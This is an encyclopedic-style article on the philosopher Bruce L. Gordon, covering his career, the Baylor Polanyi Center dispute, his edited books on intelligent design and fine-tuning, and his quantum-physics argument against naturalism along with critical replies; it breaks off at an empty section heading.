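# Bruce L. Gordon: career, books, and writing on physics, mind and AI

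## Education and career

Bruce L. Gordon is a Canadian-born philosopher of physics who teaches at Houston Christian University in Texas. He is also a senior fellow of the Center for Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design and is part of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life and the universe, which mainstream science rejects.

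In much of his work, Gordon argues against naturalism, the view that the natural world is all there is. He also argues against physicalism (which he often calls materialism), the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. He instead defends idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. In his version, God gives created minds a shared experience of a world that has no material substance.

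Gordon also approaches debates about minds and machines through idealism. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable machine could think. Many who accept it are physicalists. Gordon argues, drawing partly on quantum physics, that no purely physical system can have thoughts, an argument that would apply to machines as much as to brains. In *Beyond Materialism* (2025), a podcast episode from Mind Matters, the Discovery Institute's news site on natural and artificial intelligence, he said that it is a category mistake to call physical things conscious or to credit them with states that are about something. He was speaking about physical systems in general, and applying the remark to computers is a further step.

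### Training

Gordon trained first as a pianist and received a diploma in piano performance from the Royal Conservatory of Music in Toronto in 1982, according to *Bruce Gordon, PhD*, a Houston Baptist University staff profile from before the university changed its name. He then earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics (1986) and a master's in philosophy (1988) at the University of Calgary. He moved to the United States for a master's in systematic theology and apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief, at Westminster Theological Seminary in Philadelphia (1990). He earned his doctorate in the history and philosophy of physics at Northwestern University in 1998. None of his degrees is in physics itself, although some posts on the Mind Matters site call him a physicist.

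He wrote the dissertation with Arthur Fine, according to Academic Influence's *Bruce Gordon*. Fine was a leading philosopher of quantum mechanics, and two pieces of his work matter for what Gordon did later. The first concerns the Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly measurements on separated particles can agree if each particle carries definite values and neither affects the other. In 1982 Fine proved that the inequalities hold exactly when a single joint probability distribution covers all the quantities in the experiment, including those that nobody can measure together. Quantum mechanics violates the inequalities, so it allows no such distribution.

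Fine's other well-known contribution is the "natural ontological attitude", which he set out in the 1980s and included in the book *The Shaky Game*. He advised people to accept the results of science as true in the same everyday way that they accept the evidence of their senses, without adding anything further. On this view, realists needlessly add that science corresponds to a reality behind the appearances, and antirealists needlessly add a special theory of truth. Gordon went on to draw very large metaphysical conclusions from quantum theory, something Fine advised against.

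### The Discovery Institute and its center

Gordon became an affiliate of the Discovery Institute in 1997, before finishing his doctorate. The institute had set up the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture the year before, and renamed it the Center for Science and Culture in 2002. The center supports research, runs educational programmes in the United States and Britain, and produces articles, books and films, according to its description of itself in Stewardship's *Discovery Institute*. It has more than 40 academic fellows, in fields from astronomy to law, who do research, write and speak on its subjects.

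A senior fellowship at the center is an affiliation without academic rank, and Gordon has held his alongside university jobs. It can include funding. By 2005 the center had given 50 researchers a total of $3.6 million in fellowships of $5,000 to $60,000 a year. Other senior fellows include the biochemist Michael Behe and William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who developed much of the movement's theory.

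The center's critics judge it largely by a 1998 planning document that became public the following year. People on both sides call the plan the "wedge" strategy, after its metaphor of a wedge that would split scientific materialism. Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, quoted the document in a 2007 paper to argue that the center seeks to use public schools "to defeat scientific materialism" and to undermine secular government. The center has dismissed such readings as the work of conspiracy theorists. The dispute is relevant to Gordon because his first long academic job was at a research center that Forrest considered part of the plan.

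### The Michael Polanyi Center

Gordon spent a year at the University of Notre Dame as a visiting assistant professor and a fellow of its Center for Philosophy of Religion, then moved in 1999 to Baylor, a Baptist university in Waco, Texas. Baylor's president, Robert Sloan, wanted the university to bring Christian belief and scholarship together, and it had opened an Institute for Faith and Learning for this purpose in 1997. Under Sloan, Baylor then added the first center at a research university devoted to intelligent design. Its only staff were Dembski, the director, and Gordon, the associate director.

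Accounts differ on who had the idea. According to *Christianity Today*, Sloan recruited Dembski in person. The student newspaper, *The Baylor Lariat*, reported that the provost, Donald Schmeltekopf, and the head of the institute, Michael Beaty, had read Dembski's articles and approached him. Dembski later posted his own plan, dated March 1999, online with other documents in *The Rise and Fall of Baylor University's Michael Polanyi Center*. He proposed a counterpart to the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and a professional society for design theorists. Workshops would bring in teachers and school students, and by the third year Baylor would ideally hire Behe. He planned to spend the first year winning the faculty's trust. In a 2005 note, Dembski called that passage naive because he believed the naturalists had wanted to kill the center as soon as they saw its purpose.

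The center opened in October 1999 with little announcement. It was named after Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher who had argued that physics and chemistry cannot fully account for living things. Joe Yelderman, a Baylor geologist, told the *Lariat* that he learned of it from the university's website. Charles Weaver, a psychologist, feared that premedical students would avoid a university whose scientific integrity was in question. At a forum on 2 March 2000, faculty members raised a deeper objection with Sloan. They said that a scholar may argue for a controversial position, but that Baylor had institutionalised a view most scientists reject by founding a center for it.

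Speaking for the center, Gordon told the *Lariat*, "We are not creationists," and attributed the dispute to misunderstanding. He said the center used probability, complexity and information theory to develop a way of detecting signs of design, then examined whether such signs appear in living things or the cosmos. He said the meaning of any such signs was a question for philosophy and theology. Lewis Barker, a psychologist who was leaving Baylor for Auburn University, replied that he understood the center perfectly well and asked how the whole science faculty could be wrong and Gordon right.

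In April the center held a four-day conference on naturalism in science, "The Nature of Nature". The Discovery Institute and the John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, sponsored it. The speakers included the physicists Steven Weinberg and Alan Guth, the biochemist Christian de Duve and the philosopher John Searle, none of whom supported intelligent design. Gordon chaired a session on whether evolution and naturalism are compatible and gave a paper on whether quantum theory poses a problem for a naturalistic metaphysics. Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher of biology on the programme, said that some speakers would give all or part of their fees to groups that promote the teaching of evolution.

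Three days after the conference, the Faculty Senate voted 27 to 2 to ask the administration to dissolve the center. Sloan refused in *President Sloan Addresses Polanyi Center Issue*. He conceded that the administration could have handled the founding better, but said that some faculty had known of the plan and that presidents may start centers on their own initiative. He argued that nobody had objected when Baylor set up a center for Jewish and American studies in much the same way, so the real complaint had to be about content. Closing the center on those grounds, he said, would be a form of censorship. He added that he would be embarrassed if anyone taught creation science at Baylor, and that nobody there would have to stop teaching evolution.

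That reply addresses procedure better than the faculty's main point. Dissolving a center does not stop its staff from publishing, and Dembski kept his research post when he later lost the directorship. But Sloan also promised an outside review, and both sides accepted it.

William Cooper, a Baylor philosopher, chaired a committee of eight. According to a Baylor Faculty Senate newsletter, the committee included Ronald Numbers, a historian of creationism who had spoken at the conference, and William Klink, a physicist. Cooper later told the Baylor Faculty Senate (2000) that the members had come to campus on 8 and 9 September and interviewed seven people individually, including Gordon and Dembski. He also said they had not looked into the center's ties to the Discovery Institute.

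The report came out on 17 October. According to Brumley's summary for the university, *Baylor Releases Polanyi Center Committee Report* (2000), the committee held that research on the logic of mathematical arguments for design has a legitimate place in discussions of religion and science. It recommended that Baylor set up a faculty advisory committee and drop Polanyi's name. Its reason for dropping the name, reproduced in the Polanyi Society's *Polanyi and Intelligent Design*, was that Polanyi had explicitly denied any need for the kind of agency that intelligent design implies. Sloan accepted every recommendation.

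The movement's opponents saw less of an endorsement in the committee's report. In *Baylor's Polanyi Center in Turmoil* (2000), published by the National Center for Science Education, Eugenie Scott noted that the committee left the Institute for Faith and Learning free to include design research "if it chooses" and only "when carried out professionally". The one article the committee cited on the subject was sharply critical of Dembski. The committee also placed the work within the study of science and religion, although Dembski had planned the center to develop a scientific theory. Scott's reading fits the committee's wording better than Dembski's. In an email to supporters and the press, he called the report an "unqualified affirmation" of his work and wrote that dogmatic opponents of design "have met their Waterloo".

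Beaty had earlier urged Dembski to turn the other cheek, according to Christianity Today. The administration asked Dembski to withdraw the email, but by his own account he refused because retracting it would mean giving in to censorship. On 19 October Baylor removed him as director. Beaty said Dembski's actions after the report had "compromised his ability to serve" (Brumley 2000, *Dembski Relieved Of Duties As Polanyi Center Director*). Dembski accused the administration of "intellectual McCarthyism". He stayed on as an associate research professor until 2005.

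Gordon took over as interim director, though he said that he did not want the post permanently. Within three months he had published a short article, *Intelligent Design Movement Struggles with Identity Crisis* (Gordon, 2001), that was very different in tone from his predecessor's writing. He complained that design research had been "hijacked as part of a larger cultural and political movement", and wrote that it did not belong in public school science until scientists broadly recognised that it was contributing something. He called it at best a supplement to evolutionary biology and dismissed talk of replacing evolutionary biology as "overblown, unwarranted, and ideologically driven rhetoric". He even held that design research could proceed under methodological naturalism, the rule that science looks only for natural explanations. Scott, who was not an ally, wrote that much of the controversy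 might ease if other proponents adopted Gordon's caution.

By then the center was the Baylor Science and Religion Project, part of the Institute for Faith and Learning. By 2002 it had become the Baylor Center for Science, Philosophy and Religion, which Gordon still headed. By 2003 the university had formally dissolved the original center.

### Was the center part of the wedge?

Forrest had made the case before the conference, in a March 2000 letter to the philosopher Simon Blackburn, an invited speaker. Forrest wrote that Dembski and Gordon both belonged to the Discovery Institute's center, as did seven of the 31 confirmed participants. The wedge document called for "challenge conferences in significant academic settings" that would draw materialist scientists into open debate. On this account, having a famous physicist speak served the plan because the audience would conclude that there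 was a live scientific dispute. Forrest left Blackburn to decide whether to attend.

The center's defenders thought the university was doing its job. John Wilson (2000), who edited the Christian review *Books & Culture*, wrote "We need more centers like this". Charles Garner, a Baylor chemist, thought the center was asking important questions professionally. Antony Flew, then one of the best-known atheist philosophers in the English-speaking world, offered to defend its academic freedom.

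Baylor did have links to the institute, which co-sponsored the conference and channeled the Templeton money for Dembski's salary to the university. Dembski's plan for a campus institute also matched what the wedge strategists hoped for. But Baylor's own officers sought him out, which suggests that their aims overlapped with the institute's and that nobody had to bring anything in covertly. The review committee never examined the connection, so its review cannot settle the matter. Gordon's 2001 article rejects the wedge program on two points, the schools and the hope of "cultural renewal", which he said design theory could not support. He still kept his affiliation with the institute, and in 2005 he left Baylor to work for it.

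### Later posts and present titles

Some accounts describe Gordon as director of the Center for Science and Culture by 2008. The Houston profile, a source closer to him, lists him as Research Director. That title is safer, since Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science, has long led the center. While Gordon was there, the center launched its summer seminars for students. They began in 2007, according to Brian Miller of Intelligent Design the Future, whose February 2020 article for the center's news site describes how they started.

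In April 2010 The King's College, a Christian college in New York, named him associate professor of science and mathematics. In 2012 he moved to Houston Baptist University, which was renamed Houston Christian University in 2022. There and in earlier jobs, he has taught courses ranging from precalculus and linear algebra to the philosophy of physics and intelligent design theory. Several dates in his career come from his LinkedIn profile, including 1997 for the Discovery Institute, 2005 for the move from Baylor and 2012 for Houston.

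His present rank is less clear. The old Houston profile lists him as associate professor and scholar-in-residence, but it is well over a decade old, since it describes a book planned for 2012 as forthcoming. Houston Christian University's *Dr. Bruce Gordon Publishes Article* (2020) still calls him an associate professor. Academic Influence, which uses the university's new name, calls him Professor, and Mind Matters introduced him as "a professor" in 2025. He may have been promoted after 2020, but Americans also use "professor" loosely for any rank. Speaker biographies don't settle the question. Henry Center's *Bruce L. Gordon*, written for a theological audience, gives the Houston post and omits the Discovery Institute, while IAI's *Bruce L. Gordon*, for a British organiser of philosophy debates, gives only the senior fellowship.

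## The edited books on naturalism and intelligent design

Gordon's biographies list books he edited and chapters he wrote, but no book he wrote alone. An author note from about 2020 on Everand, a digital library, names two volumes he co-edited and four recent chapters. He may have published a monograph since then, which a library catalogue would show. Much of his argument against naturalism therefore appears in collections, often next to essays by people who reject his argument.

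### The 2001 article

In his January 2001 article, Gordon urged that intelligent design stay out of school science for the time being. He wrote that the theory would join standard scientific discussion, if it ever did, only after "a long and difficult process of quality research and publication", and that its defenders would have to give reasons anyone could assess, whatever their religion. He blamed its stigma partly on the "anti-evolutionary diatribes" of some proponents and partly on its use in Christian apologetics.

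He also defined the theory narrowly, as at best a way to describe, detect and measure goal-directedness in nature without assuming in advance that any exists. It therefore does not imply God. It would fit a life force like the one the philosopher Henri Bergson proposed, life that someone seeded on Earth from elsewhere, or evolution unfolding from finely tuned initial conditions. It would also fit several kinds of creationism, though he thought established science ruled many of them out. He again left the choice among these to philosophers and theologians, but ten years later he made it himself, with far more confidence.

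### *The Nature of Nature*

Gordon and Dembski edited *The Nature of Nature* (ISI Books, 2011), which grew out of their conference at Baylor. The programme, Michael Polanyi Center's *An Interdisciplinary Conference on the Role of Naturalism in Science* (2000), opened with the question of whether the universe is self-contained or needs something beyond itself to explain it. The book is more than a record of that meeting. Reedings' *Scrutinizing Naturalism* describes the contributors as people who attended, but the book includes essays by Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the philosopher Michael Ruse, and the programme lists neither of them.

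The book has 38 contributors, 41 essays and 963 pages, according to VoegelinView's *Examining the Role of Naturalism in Science*. To their credit, the editors included both sides. Stephen Meyer argues that an intelligent agent designed the first life, while Christian de Duve defends natural causes for evolution. Ruse calls ethics a useful illusion that natural selection produced, and Dallas Willard replies that naturalism cannot account for a good will. But Forrest had warned in 2000 that famous speakers would make design look like one side of a live scientific dispute, and the same worry applies to famous contributors.

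Gordon wrote three of the essays. One uses quantum theory to argue against naturalism. Another, "The Rise of Naturalism and Its Problematic Role in Science and Culture", is mainly a history. He traces modern science to medieval Christian Europe, where belief in a rational creator gave scholars a reason to expect order in nature. He argues that naturalism did more than any scientific discovery to exclude God from explanations of the world, and that Darwinism heightened the tension between science and belief in God.

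Gordon concludes from this history that science can be a rational search for truth only if it presupposes a "metaphysical framework of transcendent intelligent design". He rejects any compromise with biology that leaves out design, and he treats methodological naturalism as closely tied to the view that nothing exists beyond nature. In 2001 he had written that he had no attachment to methodological naturalism either way.

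In the same part of the book, Ronald Numbers writes that methodological naturalism "flourished among Christian scientists" who believed that God usually works through natural means. That is awkward for Gordon, since these scientists accepted the method without becoming atheists. Gordon's history may also be right without supporting his conclusion, because Christian belief could have helped science to start even if science no longer depends on it.

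### Fine-tuning and the multiverse

Gordon's third essay and a long appendix he wrote for *New Proofs for the Existence of God* (2010), by the Jesuit philosopher Robert Spitzer, both deal with cosmology and the fine-tuning argument. Life seems to require that many physical constants and initial conditions fall within very narrow ranges. Defenders say that chance would almost never produce such values, whereas a creator who wanted life would have reason to choose them.

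Gordon's *Balloons on a String* gives estimates of fine-tuning: 120 decimal places for the energy of empty space, one part in 10⁴⁰ for the strength of gravity, one part in a billion for the weak nuclear force, and four decimal places for the difference in mass between protons and neutrons.

His most extreme figure comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and concerns entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a state allows. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons and neutrons, with an entropy of roughly 10²¹ for each, or 10¹⁰¹ in total. If all that matter formed a single black hole, its entropy would be 10⁴³ for each particle, or 10¹²³ in total. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the black hole would allow roughly 10 to the power of 10¹²³ of them. A universe as orderly as ours therefore takes up about one part in 10 to the power of 10¹²³ of the possibilities.

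The usual alternative to a designer is a multiverse. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who defends theism, sets out this reply in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*. If there are countless universes with different laws and starting conditions, we should not be surprised that one of them supports life, and living observers could only find themselves in a universe that does.

Physicists arrive at such a multiverse by combining inflation with string theory. Inflation is the theory that a field made the very early universe expand enormously in a fraction of a second, after which the field's energy turned into ordinary matter. In "eternal" versions, the field decays only in patches while the space between them keeps expanding, so new "bubble" universes form without end. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, allows at least 10⁵⁰⁰ forms of empty space, each with its own physical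 constants. If different bubbles settle into different forms, physicists call the result the string landscape.

Gordon doubts that the bubbles would ever sample all the possibilities. Empty space drops to a lower energy far more easily than it climbs to a higher one, so the process has to start at a high energy, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it did. He adds that a process that varies the constants needs stable laws of its own, which would also need tuning. Inflation also has to shut off with a precision of at least one part in 10⁵³. Following Penrose, he argues that inflation makes the entropy problem worse. If it explains the universe's uniform temperature by giving matter time to mix, the mixing raises entropy, so the universe must have begun in a still more orderly state.

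He also suggests that 10⁵⁰⁰ universes may be too few, but his own numbers do not show this. If the four constants above are independent, their combined odds are about one in 10¹⁷³. He mentions at least seventeen others, which would need to average 19 decimal places of fine-tuning each to bring the odds to one in 10⁵⁰⁰. He concedes that nobody has made a precise calculation. The entropy figure is far larger than 10⁵⁰⁰, but it concerns a universe's initial state, not its constants, and Gordon acknowledges that eternal inflation allows unlimited starts.

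His most serious objection is to that unlimited supply. In an endless multiverse, everything possible happens over and over. Random fluctuations would sometimes produce a lone brain with false memories of a long life, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. On some calculations these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so we should expect to be Boltzmann brains ourselves. Gordon takes this to refute the theory. He also fears that scientists will use the multiverse to dismiss any improbable event, so that it "ends up explaining nothing at all", and he cites the biologist Eugene Koonin, who had used it to explain how life began by chance.

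Gordon argues separately that the universe, or multiverse, had a beginning. He relies on a theorem that Arvind Borde, Alan Guth and Alexander Vilenkin proved in 2003 about any spacetime that has, on average, been expanding. They followed the paths of particles and light backwards and showed that the expansion rate, added up along each path, cannot exceed a fixed limit. If the average rate is positive, the path must therefore have a finite length. Gordon adds the principle that whatever begins to exist has a cause, and concludes that the cause lies outside space, time and matter. He argues that equations cannot be this cause because they describe events without causing them.

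### How cosmologists answer

The theorem shows that expansion cannot stretch back forever, but it leaves open whether something came before the expansion. A universe that contracted before it expanded might not meet the theorem's condition. Guth, who also contributed to *The Nature of Nature*, has since said he suspects that the universe had no beginning.

Gordon's case therefore also depends on the philosophical claim that an infinite past is impossible. He says an infinite past would be contradictory because part of history would match the whole, event for event. But mathematicians define infinite sets by that property, so it does not make them inconsistent. Philosophers still dispute his other argument, that time could never have crossed an infinite past to reach the present.

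Some leading cosmologists share Gordon's complaint about evidence. In *Physics on Edge* (2017), George Ellis objects that string theory and multiverse theories are no longer constrained by experiment. Paul Steinhardt, one of the founders of inflation, called the multiverse "baroque, unnatural, untestable", according to Quanta Magazine. He proposed another physical theory instead, in which universes form in repeated cycles. Gordon rejects that theory too, arguing that it also needs fine-tuning and a beginning.

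Others think the theories can still prove scientifically useful. The physicist Sean Carroll supported a letter by Guth and colleagues that defended inflation as science. In *Is Inflationary Cosmology Science?*, published on Preposterous Universe, he called the multiverse "a tricky thing" but expected ordinary research to help sort it out. According to Quanta Magazine, early astronomers looked in vain for a deep reason behind the spacing of the planets, which turned out to be a matter of chance. Cosmologists also test models by discarding any in which Boltzmann brains would be typical observers. Gordon considers the proposed repairs arbitrary.

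Inflation may not need a multiverse. Mind Matters' *In an Infinity of Universes, Is Another You Reading This Article?* (2021) reported a study in which inflation did not go on forever in many viable models. That weakens the multiverse reply to fine-tuning, which helps Gordon's case. It also means his objections to an endless multiverse are not objections to inflation itself.

The figures are open to question because nobody has observed how often universes have one strength of gravity or another. Gordon gets his figure for gravity by assuming that its strength could have varied across the whole range of strengths of the known forces. That assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't give a measured probability, which both sides need to say how surprising our universe is.

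### *Biological Information* and its two publishers

The other volume Gordon co-edited, *Biological Information: New Perspectives*, applies design arguments to biology. It came from a symposium at Cornell University from 31 May to 3 June 2011. John Sanford, a courtesy associate professor of horticulture at Cornell, organised the symposium and edited the proceedings with Gordon, Behe, Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks. In their summary, the editors promise new insights from fields ranging from computer science to genetics, and argue that mutation and natural selection cannot account for all the information in living things. Gordon's biographies list him as a contributor as well as an editor, but don't specify what he wrote.

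Springer, a major scientific publisher, announced the book for 2012. Scudellari's *Publisher to Print ID Book?* reported that the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb drew attention to the listing on 27 February. The blog's post, *Springer gets suckered by creationist pseudoscience* (2012), asked whether any population geneticist had refereed the book and whether the authors had answered the published rebuttals of their arguments. Citing attendees' accounts, it also said that the organisers had not advertised the meeting or invited mainstream scientists with relevant expertise. Springer withdrew the listing and said the manuscript needed more peer review. It never published the book, which World Scientific brought out in 2013.

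The editors' supporters call this censorship. They say Springer invited the proposal and signed a contract, then gave in when an activist warned its management about the company's reputation, although no critic had read the book. Some of those involved also feared for their careers. *Creationists covering tracks on Cornell meeting; and Fuller doesn't get it* (The Panda's Thumb, 2012) quotes one attendee's review, which withheld participants' names for that reason.

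The supporters have a point about the timing, since critics judged the book by its authors and its announcement. But it was fair to ask a scientific publisher about referees, and extra review is a normal response. World Scientific's edition is free to read, so the dispute did not keep the work from its critics. Publication did not win the broad scientific recognition that Gordon had asked for in 2001.

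### The scientific case against design

Biologists object that design adds no explanation. Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Nature (*Who has designs on your students' minds?*, 2005) that proponents treat gaps in knowledge as impossible to bridge without a designer, "sort of saying that science should stop trying". If nobody says what the designer can do or would want, almost any observation is consistent with design. Biologists also reject the claim that some structures are too complex to have evolved step by step, because parts can serve other purposes before they work together. De Duve suggests in *The Nature of Nature* that genes controlling body plans may help explain such cases.

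According to The New Republic, all eight high school science teachers in Dover, Pennsylvania, told their superintendent that intelligent design "is not science". In December 2005 a federal judge agreed and barred the district from presenting it as an alternative to evolution. Gordon had opposed putting it in science classes four years earlier.

Gordon denies that he argues from ignorance. He says people know from experience that minds produce intricate, specified patterns, and know of no other cause that does. He concludes that design is an inference from a known cause, while the multiverse relies on luck. On whether this is science, he tells readers to reserve the word "for whatever you wish", because what matters is whether the conclusion is true.

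This only partly answers Alberts. Biologists say they know of another cause, natural selection acting on inherited variation. In cosmology, the difficulty is instead that every mind people have observed works inside the universe with materials already there, so experience is little guide to a mind that creates space and time.

### *Three Views on Christianity and Science*

Gordon later defended design against Ruse, an agnostic, and the theologian Alister McGrath, a fellow Christian, in Zondervan Academic's *Three Views on Christianity and Science* (2021). Each of the three wrote an essay, replied to the other two and answered their replies. Ruse argues that science and theology answer separate questions, while McGrath wants a dialogue between them. Gordon defends "constrained integration", in which science, philosophy and theology limit one another and together form a single picture of reality.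 According to the bookseller Tattered Cover's description, his reason is that everything created is the product of one divine mind.

By now Gordon considered methodological naturalism a mistake, and a strategic error for Christians to defend, according to *Robert C. Newman's Review of Three Views on Christianity and Science* (2021). McGrath, who accepts evolution, considers methodological naturalism a proper part of science and places intelligent design in theology. He thinks fine-tuning points to God without proving that God exists. Newman, a biblical scholar with a doctorate in astrophysics, found Gordon's position closest to his own but warned that many readers would be unable to follow the physics.

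Robert Bishop, who teaches physics and philosophy at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, was much harsher in Christian Scholar's Review. By his account, McGrath asked Gordon in the printed exchange to explain what "integration" meant, and Gordon did not. Bishop agreed with Ruse that Gordon used history selectively, and added that Gordon's probability arguments against evolution rest on a misunderstanding of how genetics works. He also said that McGrath, in his reply, had misidentified the kind of creationism Darwin criticised.

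Bishop objects on theological grounds that a God whom science could detect would be one more object in nature, on a level with created things. Gordon could answer that God is the source of the whole natural order, since he holds that nature is not self-sufficient and that God purposefully maintains its regularities. But Gordon would still have to explain how a scientist could tell design from the regularities that God also maintains.

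## The argument from quantum physics to a divine mind

Gordon also uses quantum physics, the theory of matter and energy at very small scales, to argue against naturalism. The argument grew out of his doctoral work on a narrower question, whether two particles of the same kind are separate individuals, as two coins are.

### Are particles individuals?

The question arises because quantum particles follow unusual statistics. Suppose two particles each go into one of two boxes at random. If they behave like coins, there are four equally likely arrangements, and the particles share a box in two of them. Photons and other bosons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements (both left, both right, one in each), so they share a box two-thirds of the time. Electrons and other fermions never share a state, so the only arrangement is one in each box. For N particles and k boxes,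 the number of arrangements is kᴺ for coins, (N + k − 1)!/(N!(k − 1)!) for bosons and k!/(N!(k − N)!) for fermions.

Swapping two bosons does not seem to produce a new arrangement. Several authors had argued that classical particles are just as indistinguishable, so quantum physics adds no new puzzle. In *Maxwell-Boltzmann Statistics and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Gordon (2002) replied that they had confused what people know with what exists. A table of life expectancy for middle-aged men stays the same if two of the men swap places, but the men still have identities. Classical particles likewise have their own paths, even if nobody tracks them. The indistinguishability of quantum particles, however, seems to belong to the particles themselves.

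He also proposed that a material individual must, at every moment, either have a definite value for a property or lack the property altogether. An electron in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, can fail this test because it has no definite position. In 2002 he concluded only that quantum statistics create "genuine puzzlement" about what exists.

His next paper, *Ontology Schmontology?* (Gordon, 2003), replied to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Physicists can describe many particles one by one or use "Fock space", which records only how many quanta are in each state. Van Fraassen held that the two descriptions are equivalent, so choosing between particles and fields is a matter of convention. Gordon answered that they match only in special cases. Fock space allows states with no definite number of particles, while the particle description allows states that nobody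 has observed. He also argued that an attempt to add labels to the quanta in Fock space failed, because the labels either do nothing or lead to wrong predictions.

These papers make a good case that quantum particles are unlike tiny coins, but they do not show that nothing physical exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory*, the physics does not settle whether quantum particles are individuals. Gordon's test also makes classical definiteness part of the meaning of "material", and a physicalist can reject that definition.

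### The argument in steps

Gordon's later writings and interviews add up to this argument:

1. Quantum physics gives only probabilities for measurement results, and no further information would remove them.
2. Measurements on distant particles give correlated results that no signal between them could produce.
3. A particle that obeys relativity has zero probability of being in any bounded region of space.
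4. Physical causes therefore cannot fully explain what people observe.
5. Every contingent fact, meaning one that could have been otherwise, has an explanation (the principle of sufficient reason). There must therefore be a non-physical explanation.
6. Explanation has to end in something that exists necessarily and chose to create this world, which is God.

Gordon, in *A Quantum-Theoretic Argument Against Naturalism*, his main essay in *The Nature of Nature*, relied on the correlations and the results about location. He offered God there as a reasonable hypothesis that he would not explore at length. By March 2024 he was calling a necessary being the "required conclusion". He did so in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, *Quantum physics and the end of naturalism*, which the Essentia Foundation, a promoter of idealism, republished as *Does quantum mechanics beckon the end of naturalism?*

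The correlations come from pairs of entangled particles, which share a quantum state. Measuring a particle's spin along any direction always gives "up" or "down". In the pairs Gordon describes, the two particles always give opposite results when measured along the same direction. The simplest explanation is that each pair leaves its source with the results already fixed for every direction.

The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 how to test this. Take three directions, a, b and c, and count the pairs in which the first particle is up along a and the second is up along b. With fixed answers, the first particle would have been down along b. It must also have an answer for c. If that answer is down, the pair would have given up–up for a and c. If it is up, the pair would have given up–up for c and b. So:

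P(a, b) ≤ P(a, c) + P(c, b)

Quantum theory predicts that each probability is ½ sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two directions. If a and b are 90° apart and c is halfway between them, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.15, which breaks the rule. Experiments agree with quantum theory. Gordon noted in 2011 that no single experiment had closed both main loopholes, a possible slower-than-light signal and detectors that miss too many particles. In 2015, several teams each closed both in a single experiment.

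The results about location come from the physicist Gerhard Hegerfeldt and the philosopher David Malament. They assumed that nobody can find a particle in two places at once, that measurements too far apart for light to connect do not disturb each other, and that a particle is not an endless source of energy. Without the last condition, Gordon told Mind Matters, one electron could power the United States forever. These assumptions imply that the probability of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero. Gordon concludes that there are no electrons, only the phenomena that people associate with them.

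### The delayed-choice quantum eraser

Gordon's first example in the 2024 essay is an experiment that seems to let a later choice change an earlier event. In a typical version, a photon can reach a screen by two paths. A second photon, entangled with the first, carries a record of the path, with state A for one path and state B for the other. If the first photon lands where the waves from the two paths are out of step by an angle φ, the second photon is then in the state (A + e^(iφ)B)/√2.

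If an experimenter measures which path the partner recorded, A and B each come up half the time, whatever φ is. Sorting the hits on the screen by A and B therefore gives two groups without stripes. The experimenter can instead erase the record by testing whether the partner is in the state (A + B)/√2 or (A − B)/√2. The probabilities are:

- plus: |1 + e^(iφ)|²/4 = (1 + cos φ)/2
- minus: |1 − e^(iφ)|²/4 = (1 − cos φ)/2

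Where φ is 0, every partner gives plus, and where φ is 180°, every partner gives minus. Each group therefore has stripes, with one group bright where the other is dark. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the whole screen has no stripes and looks the same as when the experimenter measures the path. The later choice changes how people can sort the hits, but not the total pattern.

Gordon says that choosing whether to look turns the interference (the stripes) on or off, and he concludes that at the smallest scale no material reality exists independently of measurement. But leaving the partner alone does not bring the stripes back. They appear only when someone erases the record and compares the two lists of results.

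In the Mind Matters News article *In Quantum Physics, "Reality" Really Is What We Choose To Observe*, Gordon describes measuring along one of the photon's paths. This measurement removes the interference stripes, but the detector acts on the photon's wave before the wave reaches the screen, so the choice is not causally disconnected from the result. He is right that experimenters have run eraser tests in which no light signal could link the choice to the first photon, but in those tests the choice does not change the total pattern.

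The experiment counts against the idea that a photon takes one path and nothing travels along the other. It cannot rule out every theory in which reality exists without measurement, because some of them predict the same results. It also does not show that reality depends on minds. Gordon himself says that a measurement "might not involve a conscious observer". The philosopher Barry Loewer opens *Consciousness and Quantum Theory* with the physicist David Mermin's advice to keep the puzzle of consciousness separate from efforts to understand quantum mechanics.

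Gordon also cites the "quantum Cheshire Cat", an experiment in which neutrons seemed to take one path while their spins took another. He compares this to a top's spin remaining after the top is gone. But the researchers inferred the separation from very weak measurements, averaged over neutrons they selected at the end of the experiment, and critics have explained the results as ordinary interference. His example of electric currents that flow both ways around a ring at once is better supported. It shows that fairly large systems can lack definite properties, which a physicalist can accept.

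### Bohmian mechanics

In the physicist David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have positions and a wave guides them. The theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for particles moving much slower than light. In its account of the eraser experiment, each particle takes one path while its wave takes both, and the probabilities come only from people's ignorance of where the particles started. Physicists therefore haven't established that quantum outcomes are irreducibly probabilistic.

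Gordon replies that Bohm's theory breaks down when physicists add relativity. He says it has trouble with antimatter and with changes in the number of particles, and that versions based on fields no longer explain why measurements have definite results. He adds that Bohm's particles have too few properties of their own to count as material objects.

The difficulties with relativity are serious and are a main reason most physicists do not use the theory. But Gordon goes too far in calling them insurmountable. Since the early 2000s, supporters have built versions in which particles appear and disappear. These usually need a preferred frame of reference, a hidden fact about which distant events happen at the same time. Gordon can hardly reject the theory for needing one, since he suggested in 2011 that such a frame might be metaphysically necessary.

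He considered one other main option in 2011, "relational holism", which treats an entangled pair as a single whole with properties that its parts do not have separately. He grants that this may describe the pair correctly, but says it explains nothing and argues that it leads to contradictions unless there is a preferred frame of reference. A defender could answer that the whole's behaviour can be a physical explanation even if nobody can derive it from the parts.

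### Many worlds and superdeterminism

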